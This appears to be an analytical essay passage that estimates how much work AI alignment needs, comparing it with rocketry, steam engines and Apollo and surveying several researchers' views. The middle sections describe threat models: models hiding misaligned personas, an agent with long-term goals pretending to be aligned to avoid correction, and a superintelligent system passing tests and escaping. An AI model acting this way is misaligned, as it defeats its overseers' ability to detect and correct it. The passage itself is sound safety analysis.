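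Rocketry passed through his range for alignment between 1945 and about 1954. At the end of that period, most informed observers would have said that a Moon landing was decades or generations away. Alignment seems to him further along than rocketry was then, so he thinks it is probably easier than Apollo. Part of his evidence is that investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control AI that matches people, whereas nobody made a comparable bet on rockets in 1954. But those investors may simply expect AI to be profitable, and their money doesn't show how much of the alignment problem researchers have solved.

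He puts alignment at about 10% done, or perhaps 20% without the laborious final checking, and admits that this is a gut feeling. Dividing his total of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years by those shares gives 18,000 to 270,000 for the whole job, which is mostly above his figure of 15,000 to 30,000 for steam-engine safety and far below his figure for Apollo. Using the central estimate of 3,140 instead gives 15,700 to 31,400, almost exactly the steam-engine range. That estimate uses a narrower definition than his, but his conclusion still depends on his higher count as well as on his gut feeling.

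He is sceptical that alignment resembles P versus NP. He thinks someone who believes that would have to expect most present work to be useless for superintelligent AI, and the solution to need an abstract advance that hardly anyone is pursuing. In his experience, safety comes from many layers of precautions and a lot of patient repair, as in aviation. Soares and Wentworth largely hold the view he rejects. Counting person-years can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the work done in those years was useful.

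### The hard part may still be ahead

Evan Hubinger is more worried, although he thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in late 2025 from a document for his Anthropic colleagues, he argues that little evidence so far rules out an Apollo-sized problem. He would expect researchers to succeed if they only had to remove bad behaviour that they can easily detect. But he names two harder problems and thinks researchers have met only easy versions of them.

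"Outer alignment" is the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. People can still check what current models are doing by reading transcripts, with some help from another model for long ones. A smarter system could do things too complex for people to follow, so they could not reliably tell whether it had gone wrong.

"Inner alignment" is the problem of making a model behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Researchers have seen models fail at this, but the failures were easy to spot because the models often wrote out their bad reasoning. In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways it could become catastrophic:

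- Training on text alone produces a misaligned model. He gave this a 5–10% chance and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- Further training accidentally brings out a misaligned character, or persona, that the model learned from its text. He gave this 10–15%, and expects more capable models to hide such personas better.
- Training on long tasks in the real world produces an agent with lasting goals of its own. He gave this 20–25%, and it remains his biggest concern.

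The last of these could begin with a company training a model to run a business for a long time, which rewards it for gathering money and influence. Enough of this training could turn the model into an agent with long-term goals. The agent would then pretend to be aligned so that nobody changes those goals, and because it performs well, the training would no longer correct them. When Hubinger wrote, he thought companies had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

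His argument is a good reason not to treat success with today's models as proof that the problem is ordinary. It is also hard to test, because someone can always say that the hard part is still ahead. But Hubinger did change one of his estimates when larger models trained on text didn't become misaligned.

### Enough effort, but not enough time

A problem can need a manageable amount of work and still be too much for the time available. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* responds to Hubinger's optimism about the easier end of Olah's scale. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, 71 years before Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out the brakes and, according to one story, drove it into a wall. In the essay's thought experiment, readers have to build that vehicle in 1765, knowing that they will die if they get anything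 wrong.

In the essay's main scenario, a company aligns an AI that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then builds a superintelligent one. The old methods fail on the new system in ways that a little tinkering would fix, but the system passes the tests that caught its predecessor's faults and escapes before anyone can make the changes. In another scenario, the company knows how to align the system but skips the work because a competitor is close behind.

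Readers objected that Olah's "steam engine" probably means a world where developers don't have to succeed on the first attempt. One added that the scenario shows only that a new kind of failure could appear at each step, not that one is likely to. These are fair criticisms of the essay's claim that we would *likely* die. They also imply that Olah's scale combines how much work the problem needs with how many attempts people get, and steam engineers had two centuries of attempts.

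The forum post's author has a similar worry. If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, he expects its cumulative work to be about two and a half times as large in five years, so a job that is 10–20% done now would be 25–50% done. With 50% growth a year, it would be 40–80% done. He wants the job finished within about five years, and even the faster growth would be too slow for that.

### Would more researchers bring faster progress?

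Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, writes that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that countries could reduce it to 7% if they had the political will to coordinate and invested heavily in safety. Others argue that we should expect slow progress from a field with a few hundred people, and that it may need tens of thousands for decades. They add that researchers who feel stuck are poor judges of how far they have to go. For example, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away just two years before he helped build an aeroplane that flew.

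Critics of rapid growth reply that companies facing a difficult technical problem usually assign a few of their best people to it, not 10,000. A large group tends to conform and may start working on whatever is easy to measure. Some senior alignment researchers have complained that newcomers take up much of their time and make it harder to think. The evidence on both sides is mostly anecdotal.

Cotton-Barratt takes a middle position. He argues that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefit of research should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each doubling then adds roughly the same benefit, whether from 1,500 researcher-years to 3,000 or from 3,000 to 6,000. More people would still help, but each would help less than the one before, even in a small field.

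### How youth and difficulty can both be true

The lack of a finding shows only that a field has had less work than it needs (*C* < *D*). People who call the field young and people who call the problem hard can both be right, because *C* can be small while *D* is large. If alignment needs 30,000 researcher-years and has had 3,140, about nine tenths of the work is still to come, as in a young field, and it also needs three times as much work as the hardest ordinary field in the example.

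Whether the field is young or the problem is hard matters less if the field grows fast. If the workforce kept growing by 21% a year, cumulative effort would reach 30,000 researcher-years in late 2037 and 300,000 in late 2049. A problem that needed ten times as much work would therefore take only 12 years longer. This is a best case, because it assumes that the field could grow to about 57,000 researchers by 2049 and that they could divide the work.

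Several of the best-known pessimists don't claim that the technical problem is extraordinarily hard. Soares is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the challenges he considers central, and in *A central AI alignment problem* he calls it "flatly false" that his pessimism rests on the problem being extraordinarily hard. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objects that people have to succeed on their first critical attempt, before they have learned which simple methods work. He doesn't call any of the difficulties he lists impossible for ordinary human science if people had 100 years.

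According to Transformer, Stuart Russell has also said that safe AI is possible, but that companies won't achieve it without regulation because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. All three could accept that alignment is young and eventually solvable, and still expect it to go badly. Twelve extra years would have mattered little to eighteenth-century electricians, but the forum post's author assumes that alignment researchers have five to 20 years in total.
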